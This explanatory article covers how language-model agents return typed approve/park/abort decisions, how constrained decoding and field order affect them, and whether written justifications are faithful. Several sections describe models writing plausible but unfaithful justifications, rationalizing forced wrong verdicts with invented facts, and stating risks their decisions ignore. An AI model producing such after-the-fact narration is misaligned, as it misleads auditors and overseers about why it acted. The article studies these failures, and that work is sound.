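# Approve, park or abort: structured decisions by language-model agents and the justifications they record

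## What a structured decision is, with one example

A structured decision is an answer from an AI agent in a fixed form that other software can read and act on. Its main part is one value from a short list, such as approve, park or abort. It usually also includes a written justification, which the system stores with the decision. Companies use structured decisions when an agent's answer has effects outside the conversation, such as paying an invoice, refunding a customer or opening an account.

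A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own it can only write. An *agent* is a program, usually driven by a language model, that can also take actions through *tool calls*. Shaw (2026) explains in *No Decision Without a Record* that a tool call names a tool, such as "send e-mail", and gives it arguments. Other software then carries out the call, so loose wording becomes a problem. If a model is asked whether to pay an invoice, it may reply that the payment looks fine, though somebody should perhaps check the account. A colleague would know what to do with that reply, but a payment system could not determine from it whether to send the money.

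Developers handle this by giving the model a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the fields an output must have and the values each field may take. *Strict tool use*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes a small schema for a weather tool. It requires a location field containing text, limits the unit field to "celsius" or "fahrenheit", and permits no other fields. Programmers call a list of allowed values, such as the two units, an *enum*. The same page mentions a booking system that requires the number 2 in its passenger field and fails if the model writes "two". Software can enforce the schema while the model is generating by blocking every continuation that would break it, a method called *constrained decoding*. A schema whose decision field allows only "approve", "park" and "abort" produces a *typed decision*, which software can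 use to choose its next step without interpreting any prose.

### A payment of 8,400 euros

For example, a company might use an agent to release payments to suppliers. The agent receives a request to pay 8,400 euros to a supplier whose bank details changed two days earlier. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have posed as the supplier, sent in a new account number and waited for the next invoice.

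The agent can read the invoice, which matches a purchase order and a delivery note. It can also read the supplier's record, which shows the old account, the new account and the date of the change; both accounts are at banks abroad. It has the e-mail that asked for the change and a list of earlier payments, all of which went to the old account. It also has the company's payment policy, which forbids payment after a change of bank details until a member of the finance team has confirmed the new account by phone, using the number the company held before the change. The file contains no note of such a call. The agent cannot tell who really sent the e-mail, and it has no tool for making phone calls.

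Its output looks like this:

```json
{
  "evidence": [
    "supplier record: bank details changed 2 days ago",
    "supplier file: no phone confirmation",
    "payment policy: confirm new account before paying"
  ],
  "justification": "The supplier's bank details changed two days ago and nobody has confirmed the new account by phone, as the payment policy requires.",
  "decision": "park",
  "resume_condition": "Finance confirms the new account by phone, on the old number."
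}
```

The payment software needs only the third field. The evidence field shows a human reader where to look. The justification field holds free text, so the schema can require it to be present but cannot check whether it is true. The resume condition names the event that would reopen the case. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) also requires an action on hold to carry a deadline and an instruction for what happens when it passes.

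### Other names for the same states

In the payment example, approve sends the payment, park holds the request with its context saved, and abort ends the request, so trying again requires a new one. Other systems divide the possible outcomes differently.

Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*, an engineering post from an expense-management software company, describes an agent that sorts expenses into approve, reject and needs review. The agent fully handled more than 65% of approvals. Ramp's engineers preferred these categories to a confidence score because models tended to report 70 to 80 percent confidence whatever the case. They also insisted that "unsure" should not look like an error. Ramp's help page for the product, *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, words the labels as advice rather than actions: approval recommended, requires review and rejection recommended.

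At Ramp, a language model makes the judgement. Other systems, such as Shaw's and the one described in *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), put a separate layer between the agent and its tools to check each proposed call against written rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a developer's own script decide on each tool call by returning one of four documented answers. Two proposals from 2026 divide the waiting state into two outcomes. The specification *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) has one for actions that need a person's approval and another for actions whose context is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction.

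| System | Goes ahead | Waits | Refused or ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment example | approve | park | abort |
| Ramp, engineering post | approve | needs review | reject |
| Shaw | ALLOW | REQUIRE_APPROVAL | DENY |
| Fatmi | PERMIT | DEFER | DENY |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | allow | ask, defer | deny |
| *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* | ALLOW, MODIFY | STEP_UP, DEFER | DENY |
| *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* | Permit | Hold, Escalate | Deny |

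The table's rows match only roughly. "Defer" means waiting for a person's approval in Fatmi's system and waiting for better information in the AARM specification, while in Claude Code it ends the agent's turn so that the tool call can resume later. The match is even weaker in the last column, because abort in the payment example is stronger than a denial, which often stops one attempt and leaves the agent free to try something else. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a feature of the coding agent Codex, the agent should look for a materially safer path after a denial, or else stop and ask the user.

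Some lists of outcomes are longer. *Provable Compliance* (2026), a protocol for payment systems, has eight, including Step-Up, Hold, Prohibit and Stale/Unknown. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) has an agent proceed, correct itself or escalate, with no outcome that simply ends the matter. No single standard covers these outcomes. Fatmi complained that the field lacked even a shared mechanism for authorising an agent's actions at the moment of execution, and the proposals above have not converged on a vocabulary either. A label's meaning therefore has to be found in the documentation of the system that uses it.

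### The reason, the cause and the text

The question "Why did the agent park the payment?" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) sets out a standard distinction in the philosophy of action between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which somebody acts. In its example, a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity, which is a reason for a Chancellor to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor may instead introduce the tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The tax may still be right, but its effect on obesity played no part in her decision. In a simpler case from Derek Parfit, a person who fails to notice that a canal is frozen has a reason not to jump in, but is not motivated by it.

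Suppose the corrupt Chancellor's office puts out a press release about child obesity. Every sentence in it could be true, and it would still mislead anyone who wanted to know why the tax exists.

The parked payment has the same three parts. The *reason* supporting the decision is that the policy requires a phone confirmation and the file contains none. The *cause* is whatever in the input and the model's computation made the model output "park" rather than "approve". This use of "cause" leaves open whether a language model can have motives. The *text* is the sentence in the justification field. An auditor can read the text and check the reason against the policy and the file, but the cause is much harder to determine.

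Researchers call a justification *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing and *faithful* if it reports what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg drew this distinction in 2020 and, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts, stressed that an explanation can have either property without the other. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) counts an explanation as plausible if it seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct.

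Suppose the payment agent's model has learned to park every payment to a bank abroad, which nobody intended or knows about. The supplier's old and new accounts are both abroad, so the agent would have parked this payment even if the bank details had never changed. Its written justification is still sound, because the policy requires a phone call and nobody has made one. It is also plausible, and a finance manager would accept it without a second look. But it is unfaithful, because the change of bank details did not affect the outcome.

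The fault does no harm here, since parking was correct. But when a domestic supplier's details change later, the habit does not apply, so the agent approves the payment and the money goes to a fraudster. An auditor who had read the first justification would have expected the agent to catch that case.

The reverse can also happen. If the agent had written "parked because the account is at a foreign bank", the justification would have been faithful, but the reason would have been a bad one under this company's policy. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the general point that a model can get an answer wrong and still explain faithfully how it got there. Someone trying to repair the agent would find this justification more useful than the one it actually recorded.

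It is hard to tell a faithful justification from an unfaithful one because nobody can observe the decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses one such proxy, counting an explanation as faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar cases. An auditor who read the payment justification would predict that the agent approves once the bank details are old and settled, and that prediction fails if the agent has the foreign-bank habit. The same paper reports that models' explanations of themselves generally do help with such predictions, so the foreign-bank example illustrates a possibility rather than the normal case.

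A model's decisions can fail to match its written assessments. *Governed Agentic Process Automation* (Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti, 2026) describes a test in which two language models read 166 profiles of new employees and chose how much scrutiny each one needed. In 43 cases the rules required a person's approval. One of the models, Qwen2.5, identified elevated risk in its written assessments but sent none of the 43 to a person. The assessments may still have influenced its decisions. In the paper's example of a sensitive profile, the model proposes "enhanced" handling, one of the milder options, so the perceived risk may have pushed the decision in the right direction but not far enough. Even so, anyone who read only the assessments would have misunderstood what the system was doing.

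Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, describes the worst case as a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator, where one process makes the choice and another supplies good reasons for it afterwards. Wang is writing about models that explain human decisions, but the same worry applies to a model that fills in its own justification field. The model can make a good decision and write a good justification that has no connection to how it made that decision.

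### Justification, reasoning trace and log of actions

The justification is also easy to confuse with the *reasoning trace*, the working text in which many models go through the material before answering. The payment agent's trace might run to several pages and consider approving the payment before choosing park. The justification is the sentence the model puts in the required field. Neither is a record of the model's computation, and Wang points to research in which the intermediate text may or may not be what the model uses to reach its answer.

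Often the trace is not available. In OpenAI's Auto-review, a second agent reviews actions that the main agent proposes to take outside its sandbox, and returns a decision with a rationale. According to OpenAI, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can therefore give grounds for allowing or refusing the action, but it cannot report what led the main agent to propose it.

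The *log of actions* is a separate record of what the tools did. Shaw tested a system that commits every decision to a record before answering, and deliberately crashed, froze and disconnected parts of it over 70 runs and 155,946 requests. Every decision that reached a client was in the record, but the record also contained decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions that arrived after the client's two-second deadline. So an "approve" in the decision record doesn't prove that 8,400 euros left the account, and someone has to check the log of payments to confirm it.

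Researchers do not consistently distinguish these terms. Bandara and colleagues, for example, treat a "reasoning trace log" as the agent's equivalent of audit memory, conflating the model's working text with the stored record.

Two questions remain about the parked payment, and they need different evidence. First, if the schema allows only approve, park or abort and requires a justification, what does that guarantee about the answer and about what happens to the money? Second, if the recorded reason is the changed bank details, what does that prove about why the agent parked the payment?

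## How a model is made to answer within a schema

A developer can get a typed decision by asking for it in the prompt, checking each answer and retrying if it is invalid, having the model call a tool, or blocking every token that would break the schema. The methods differ mainly in what happens when the model writes something the payment software cannot read.

The simplest method is a prompt that describes the JSON object, names the three permitted decisions and tells the model to write nothing else. Small models often fail to comply. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked three models with fewer than two billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to answer short problems in JSON, and only 61.5% of the answers fitted the schema. Larger models do better, but not well enough for a payment system. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a model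 the company had trained to follow complicated schemas matched them only 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark.

Developers can add software that checks each answer against the schema and asks the model again if the answer does not fit. OpenAI's current documentation recommends this for *JSON mode*, an older setting that ensures valid JSON but not that the JSON fits a particular schema. Retrying works with any model, though each attempt takes time and the next one may fail too. As Ray notes, a retry does not correct a wrong answer in valid JSON. The developer can log rejected answers, however, so that an auditor can later see that an agent first wrote "escalate" and then, after the rejection, "approve".

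The decision can also be a tool call. The developer defines a tool, such as "record_decision", whose arguments are the fields of the payment schema. The model may still get the arguments wrong or skip the tool. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini an optional tool for submitting answers to maths problems, and the model called it in 8 cases out of 100. Forcing the call solves that problem but has a drawback, which Fan also measured. Strict tool use deals with wrong arguments by applying constrained decoding to them.

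Of these methods, only constrained decoding prevents badly formed answers rather than discouraging or catching them. When OpenAI added it to the model that had scored 93%, the score rose to 100%.

### From schema to token

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding acts after the model assigns the probabilities and before the software picks a token.

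Before generation starts, the software translates the schema into a *grammar*, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. For the payment schema, the rules would require an opening brace, the field name "evidence", a list of strings and so on, up to a "decision" field that holds one of three words. OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, which can describe structures nested to any depth. Other systems use finite-state machines, which cannot do that in general but are enough for a flat schema like this one. In 2024, the translation took OpenAI under ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. The company then stored the result for reuse.

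At each step of generation, the software uses the grammar and the text so far to work out which tokens may come next. An opening brace is allowed as the first token, but not halfway through a field name. Nearly any text is allowed inside the justification field. After the opening quotation mark of the decision field, the software allows only tokens that can begin "approve", "park" or "abort".

The software then *masks* the other tokens, setting their probability to zero. What remains no longer adds up to one, so the software *renormalises* it, dividing each remaining probability by their total. If p(v) is the probability the model gave to token v, the new probability is

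q(v) = p(v) / Z if the schema allows v, and q(v) = 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens. The software picks a token from q, adds it to the text and works out the next allowed set.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call Z the *feasible mass* and measure the distortion at each step as log(1/Z). If Z is 1, the model already gave all its probability to valid tokens, and the mask changes nothing. If Z is close to zero, the software is choosing among tokens to which the model gave almost no probability. The distortions add up over the length of the answer.

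In practice, a model constrained by masking also gets a description of the format, because masking does not supply one. OpenAI warns that in JSON mode, a model whose prompt never mentions JSON may produce whitespace until it reaches the length limit, because the format allows whitespace. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) excludes masking without a format description from its experiments because that setup produced incoherent text. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* documentation says that the company adds a description to the prompt automatically.

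### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose the payment agent has reached the decision field, each decision is a single token, and the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "escalate", which is not in the schema. The allowed tokens have a total probability of Z = 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.40, and dividing each of their probabilities by Z gives the last column.

| Decision | Model's probability | After masking |
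|---|---|---|
| escalate | 0.60 | 0 |
| approve | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| park | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| abort | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The model had put a probability of 0.65 on the two answers that would have held the payment for human review. After masking, those answers have 0.125 between them, so the 8,400 euros will most likely leave the account unless a written rule overrides the decision. The output is valid, and the decision record shows "approve", as it would if the model had been certain. The record does not show the model's original preference for "escalate". The software computed Z, and a developer who runs the model could store it, but the JSON object has no field for it.

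These numbers are invented, and a capable model with the three options in its prompt would probably move most of the 0.60 to "park". The danger is greatest when the prompt and the schema disagree, for instance when the payment policy in the prompt uses the phrase "escalate to finance" and the schema uses another word. It also arises when no option fits the case. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it, and suggests telling the model what to return in such cases. In a decision schema, this means including an option for "cannot tell", which can be "park", and explaining it in the prompt.

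Masking one token at a time can also go wrong when a forbidden answer starts with the same token as a permitted one. Suppose the model splits "approve" into "approv" and "e", and its most likely answer is "approval needed", which is not on the list. Its first-token probabilities are 0.70 for "approv", 0.20 for "park" and 0.10 for "abort". The mask blocks none of these, because each can begin a permitted answer. But "approval needed" accounts for 0.60 of the 0.70, and "approve" for only 0.10. Once the software has picked "approv", the mask permits only "e", so the output is "approve" even though the model was more likely to request approval.

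If the software had compared whole answers instead, "approve" would have had a probability of 0.10, "park" 0.20 and "abort" 0.10. Rescaled to sum to one, these would have given "park" the highest probability, one half. Lee and colleagues describe methods that approximate this whole-answer distribution, because sampling from it exactly is intractable in general. With three short labels, a developer can score each complete label. It is even easier to choose labels that do not share a beginning with a likely alternative.

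### What the schema costs in accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes answers worse. Most of the evidence comes from maths problems, whose answers are easy to check.

Reddy and colleagues tested six open models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Each model answered with a plain prompt, with a prompt that described the JSON schema, and with the schema prompt plus masking, which enforced the schema. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% with the plain prompt, 71.2% with the schema prompt and 43.6% when masking was added. The researchers attribute the 27.6-point drop to the text that masking forces the model to produce. In their explanation, a model that tends to begin "The answer is" gives very little probability to an opening brace, so forcing the brace makes it continue from text it would rarely have produced,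 and this affects its answer.

Lee and colleagues also separated the two effects and found the reverse. Across six open models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats, asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered them by another 1.6.

When the schema was only requested, Ray's small models gave the right answer 19.7% of the time. When it was enforced, every answer was valid but only 11.0% were right, and the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. In a second test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to fill in a calendar entry. It produced valid JSON every time, with or without enforcement, but its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. Nearly all the new errors were in the length of the meeting. A request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180, which a calendar program would accept.

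However, *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, October 2026) reports that constraints help. It compares eleven open models with and without masking, keeping the prompt and the expected output format the same. Constraints that carried information about the answer helped most. In one task the model had to join the last letters of four names, and allowing only four-letter answers removed many mistakes. The gains reached 17.4%.

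Much of this disagreement comes from how the papers score a correct answer in a broken format. Nguyen and colleagues count it as wrong, because software cannot use it. Lee and colleagues recover the answer from the text where they can and count it as right. Ray and Reddy's group report results under both rules, and their conclusions change depending on which rule they use.

| Study | A correct answer in a broken format counts as | Change when the schema is enforced |
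|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, MATH500 | right | down 9.4 to 27.6 points |
| Reddy and colleagues, MATH500 | wrong | between down 0.4 and up 3.4 points |
| Ray, main test | right | down 8.7 points |
| Ray, main test | wrong | down 1.0 point |
| Lee and colleagues | right | down 1.6 points on average |
| Nguyen and colleagues | wrong | up, by as much as 17.4% |

A company that needs valid JSON may therefore lose little accuracy by enforcing the schema. Enforcement does, however, change the kind of failure. The payment software stops when it cannot read an answer, and somebody looks into it, but it processes a wrong "approve" in valid JSON without stopping.

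Scoring cannot explain the result of Ray's calendar test, where all the answers were valid under both conditions, though that test covered only one small model on one task. Nor does it explain why masking lowered scores so much more in Reddy's experiments than in Lee's, since both gave credit for answers in a broken format. Reddy's models were older and may often have failed to follow the format until masking forced them to. If so, the drop attributed to masking includes the drop caused by using the format at all.

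Nguyen and colleagues also offer a proof that masking cannot reduce accuracy. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and assume that the schema allows the correct answer. Masking then divides that answer's probability by the product of the Z values from each step. Since no Z is greater than 1, the probability can only rise or stay the same. In the missing-option example, the schema did not allow "escalate", so if that was the correct answer, masking reduced its probability from 0.60 to zero.

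Even when the assumption holds, the proof guarantees less than a finance department might want. Suppose "park" was the correct answer. Masking raised its probability from 0.05 to 0.125, as the proof guarantees, but it also raised the probability of a wrongful payment from 0.30 to 0.75. Accuracy treats an unusable answer and a wrongful payment as equally bad, while the company would consider the wrongful payment worse.

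#### Reasoning first, and the strength of the model

The papers largely agree that models usually do better if they can reason freely before filling in the schema. Fan tested GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems in four ways. It scored 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode, 34% when the prompt demanded a long and detailed JSON object, and 10% when it had to call a tool. For the tool call, the model wrote only the arguments, with no visible reasoning first. Reddy and colleagues had models write a free draft and then produce the constrained answer with the draft in view, which raised their smallest model's score from 15.2% to 39.0% on school-level problems. Nguyen and colleagues, who defend masking, also find that reasoning inside JSON generally does worse than reasoning outside it.

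Current products often allow for this. Anthropic, for example, applies the grammar only to the final response, not to the thinking before it. That may not prevent the whole drop in performance, since Reddy and colleagues found that one small reasoning model's score still fell from 63.2% to 51.2% when they constrained only its answer.

Stronger models generally lose less accuracy when they answer in a set format. Fan found no meaningful loss for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 89.3% in free text and 88.7% in JSON. But Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on very hard competition problems, or seven answers out of 133, so Fan argues that the loss depends on how close a task comes to the model's limits. Lee and colleagues found that three recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when asked to use a format.

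One of those three was Claude Haiku 4.5, which dropped 36 points in Fan's experiment. Fan's schema required the model to restate the problem, list the known values, give an approach and check every step, and many of Haiku's answers were cut off at the length limit. When Haiku reasoned first and formatted afterwards, it recovered about 80% of the loss. Evidently, how much a schema requires the model to write can matter more than whether a schema is used at all.

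Field names also affect the output, because the model reads each name before it writes the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) renamed a reasoning field from "steps" to a full instruction to solve the problem step by step, and changed nothing else. On school-level maths, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. When the prompt contained the same instruction, the Llama model's score rose to 68.5% instead. The effects were mostly smaller and less certain on harder problems.

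A payment agent has to pick one of three words and write a sentence or two. If it uses a recent large model that reasons before answering, the schema probably reduces its accuracy very little. But none of these experiments tested payment decisions, and Le's results suggest that renaming the "justification" field to "risks identified" could change how often the agent approves. A company can check this by running the same past cases through both versions of the schema and counting the answers that are valid but wrong.

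### Where the providers' guarantees stop

OpenAI and Anthropic both guarantee that an answer will match the developer's schema, with exceptions. The model may refuse a request on safety grounds, and the refusal need not follow the schema. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field of the response. Anthropic marks it with a stop reason but returns the same status code as for a success, so software that checks only for error codes will treat it as a normal answer. An answer that reaches the length limit can also break off partway through the JSON. Payment software has to check for refusals and incomplete answers before reading the decision field, and should treat neither as an approval.

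Anthropic's page lists a less obvious exception, which is that the model may return a permitted value with different capitalisation, without an error or warning. This typically affects a word after a space, so "park" is less at risk than "Needs review" would be. Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalisation when they compare values.

Some rules cannot go into the schema. Anthropic's version does not support minimum and maximum values for numbers or minimum lengths for text, and a request that includes them returns an error. A developer who wants to cap an approved payment at 10,000 euros therefore has to write that check in ordinary code. OpenAI's version accepts numerical limits, but neither company lists a minimum length among its supported rules for text, so a schema that only requires a justification would accept an empty one. A developer can use a pattern to require at least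 one character, but a single full stop would satisfy it.

Schemas can also be too complicated. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools and 24 optional fields in a request, and stops preparing a grammar after 180 seconds. The payment schema is well within these limits, but an agent with access to a whole accounting system might come close to them.

Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead. In 2024 OpenAI had recommended including a field for reasoning steps to improve answers. A developer who follows that advice on Claude to get a fuller justification may end up with no decision.

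Both companies guarantee only the form of the output. OpenAI said at launch that the model could still make mistakes in the values, such as a wrong step in an equation. The payment agent's decision and justification can likewise fit the schema and still be wrong.

### Models that return probabilities instead of text

A *decision model* avoids part of the problem by not writing text. In *Jarvis*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use one called JEV in a voice assistant that runs several tasks while the user keeps talking. If the user says "make it sixty dollars", the assistant must work out whether this changes the snack budget, the game it is building or something else. Ordinary code lists the operations possible at that moment, and JEV returns a probability for each. JEV can also give the probability that a statement is true, or a score on a scale. The code carries out the most likely operation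 only if its probability reaches a threshold, normally 0.8. Below that, the code changes no task and passes the request to a language model, which answers or asks the user a question.

In 576 test calls, JEV returned a correct answer above its threshold within one second 91.0% of the time, and its median response time was 0.30 seconds. Two general language models that chose from the same options took a median of 1.57 and 3.14 seconds and never answered within one second. When the limit was 3.5 seconds and safely falling back when unsure also counted as correct, JEV was right in 94.4% of calls and the other two in about 80%. These calls tested decisions about a voice assistant's tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well such a model would judge a supplier's bank details.

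This design passes the model's uncertainty to the software. When an agent only writes "approve", the software can't tell whether the probability behind it was 0.75 or 0.99. A decision model returns that probability, and with a threshold of 0.8 the payment in the missing-option example would have gone to a person. That would have been partly luck, because a model that spreads its probabilities over only the listed options can't show that it would have preferred an unlisted one. With slightly different numbers, "approve" would have passed. JEV makes a missing option less likely to do harm by always listing a general option that hands the request to a language model.

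A company also needs to check a model's probabilities against the outcomes of its own past cases before relying on them. For the speed test, Wang and colleagues set each model's threshold separately, so that at most 1% of the control operations it triggered on a set of practice cases would be wrong. JEV's threshold was 0.43, and the other models' were 0.95 and 1.00. A probability of 0.8 from one model may therefore mean something quite different from 0.8 from another.

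A decision model cannot give a reason for its decision. An auditor who finds "park, 0.91" in the record knows the decision and the strength of the preference, but not whether the missing phone call, the foreign bank or the size of the invoice affected it. The auditor has no sentence to compare with the policy and the file, and the finance team doesn't learn what would settle the case. A developer could ask a language model to write a justification afterwards, but that would be the predictor-and-narrator arrangement described in Wang's paper on decision explanation.

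## What the justification field contains and where it stands

A decision model returns only a probability, but an agent that writes text can record a reason next to its decision. In the payment example, the justification field comes before the decision field. The order makes no difference to the payment software, which looks up each field by name, but it can affect the model's output because each field can depend only on what the model has already written.

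### Decision first or justification first

Most language models generate text from left to right, so each token depends on the input and on the tokens before it. Let x stand for everything the payment agent receives, d for its decision and j for its justification, and let p(d | x) be the probability of d given x. If the schema puts the decision first, the model draws

d from p(d | x), then j from p(j | x, d).

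If the schema puts the justification first, the model draws

j from p(j | x), then d from p(d | x, j).

If the decision comes first, the model writes its justification after "approve" or "park" is already fixed, so the wording cannot affect the decision. If the justification comes first, the decision depends partly on what the model has just written. For example, writing that nobody has confirmed the new account makes "park" more likely, while writing that the invoice matches the purchase order makes "approve" more likely.

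Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, call the decision-first order premature commitment and point out that a JSON schema with a fixed key order can force it. They had Qwen2.5-7B solve maths problems with its reasoning either before or after the answer. Putting the answer first lowered accuracy by up to 67% in relative terms, and accuracy on a set of school-level problems was only about 23%. Maths is an extreme case, because the answer depends on intermediate results that the model has nowhere to work out if it answers first, whereas the payment decision needs only a few facts from the file.

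A model that commits to an answer too early may go on to contradict itself. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its thinking mode off, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt to work through the situation, task, action and result, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials. Jo then put the same steps inside the much longer prompt of an interview-coaching product, which also included an instruction to lead with specifics. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. One answer began by recommending a walk and then explained, correctly, why the car had to be at the car wash. The long prompt differed in many other ways, so answering before reasoning may account for only part of the drop.

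A payment agent that did the same would record "approve" beside a statement that nobody had confirmed the account. The software would send the money, but an auditor could see the contradiction. Often, though, the justification supports the wrong decision, and there is no contradiction to see. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, forced a fact-checking model to output a wrong verdict and then let it write the justification. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right one. In the other 56% it supported the wrong verdict, mostly with faulty logic and sometimes with invented facts.

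Asking a model for a justification can change its decision even when the justification comes second. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) tested 13 models with a prompt that told them to answer immediately and then justify the answer, and with one that asked only for the answer. Asking for the justification raised accuracy in 84.62% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The instruction to justify is part of x, so it can affect d even though j is written after d. Many of the gains were small. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, went from 7.1% to 11.6% on one set of competition problems. Still, adding a justification field to a company's schema, even in last place, will probably change some decisions.

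### How much the order changes decisions

Two studies from 2026 tested the order on judgements rather than calculations, and their results look very different.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer survey questions about affordable housing in the role of a described resident. They ran 90 matched prompt sets in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and a brief explanation followed by the choice. Each set had four questions, so each model had 360 comparisons between the choice-alone format and each of the two formats with explanations.

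Devasier gave three models claims to check and the evidence for checking them, then asked for a true-or-false verdict and a justification. The models were tested with the verdict first and with the justification first.

| Study and model | Measure | Decision first | Justification first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 14B | agreement with direct choice | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| Cai and colleagues, Phi-4 14B | agreement with direct choice | 79.4% | 70.3% |
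| Cai and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | agreement with direct choice | 98.6% | 64.7% |
| Devasier, LLaMA 3.1 8B | accuracy | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Devasier, Qwen3-8B | accuracy | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| Devasier, LLaDA-8B | accuracy | 86.2% | 89.0% |

In the housing study, explaining before choosing changed between a fifth and a third of the choices. Some of that is chance, because the models sampled their answers with some randomness. The decision-first column shows roughly how much. Even when Phi-4 gave its explanation afterwards, its choices differed from its direct choices about 21% of the time, so the order itself may have added only about 9 points. For Gemma, the order added about 34 points.

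In the fact-checking study, no model's accuracy moved by more than three points. But accuracy can miss changes in individual verdicts that agreement would show. If ten verdicts go from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. Similarly, in the housing study, 15.3% of Phi-4's choices became less supportive of the housing and 14.4% became more supportive, leaving its average almost unchanged.

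The models also differ in how they produce answers. Qwen3-8B reasoned in a separate trace before answering in either order. LLaDA is a *masked diffusion model*, which starts with a blank text of fixed length and fills in the positions over many steps, in any order. It settled its verdict within the first few steps even when the prompt asked for the justification first. LLaMA was the only model in the study that wrote from left to right without reasoning beforehand, and Devasier ran it once in each order.

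The effect of field order probably also depends on the task. A model checking a claim against attached evidence may reach the right answer whichever field comes first. A resident's opinion of a housing project has no right answer, so the first consideration the model mentions may determine its response. The 8,400-euro payment is closer to fact-checking, because the policy and the file determine the correct decision. Field order would probably matter more if the agent had to park "unusual" payments, because that rule would leave more to its judgement.

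Justifying first does not always improve the decision. When Devasier stopped LLaDA from settling its verdict until it had written 90% of the justification, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. The model often had the right verdict early and lost it as errors built up in the text. *Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) gives examples from models that answer questions about images. In one, a model accepted a correct statement when it answered first, but when it reasoned first, it considered what is typical of a cuisine instead of what the picture showed and rejected the statement. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports mixed results for model judges, which pick the better of two answers. Without a prior explanation, they generally did worse on easy comparisons, but a few of the strongest models did as well or slightly better on hard ones.

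*Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) proposes asking each question in both orders and treating different answers as a sign that at least one is unreliable. A company could have its payment agent run large payments through both versions of the schema and park any that get different decisions. This requires a second call for each large payment.

### Models that reason before filling in any field

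Many current models write a reasoning trace before any part of the JSON. Anthropic explains that Claude uses this thinking in its final answer. If r is the trace, the model first samples r from p(r | x) and then writes both fields conditioned on r. When the trace has already concluded that the payment should be parked, the order of the fields makes little difference.

Qwen3-8B's nearly equal scores fit this account. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports results that fit it too. In that study, 20 models chose between gambles and were asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a short mathematical one. The request shifted the choices of conversational models much more than those of reasoning models. This is only indirect evidence about field order, because the study varied the kind of explanation rather than its position.

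With such a model, the justification is a short account written after most of the deliberation, even if it comes before the decision in the JSON. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* points developers who want to see more of the deliberation to a summary of the model's thinking, which comes separately from the JSON. The JSON can still hold supporting evidence or a brief list of what the agent did.

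### Why influence does not prove faithfulness

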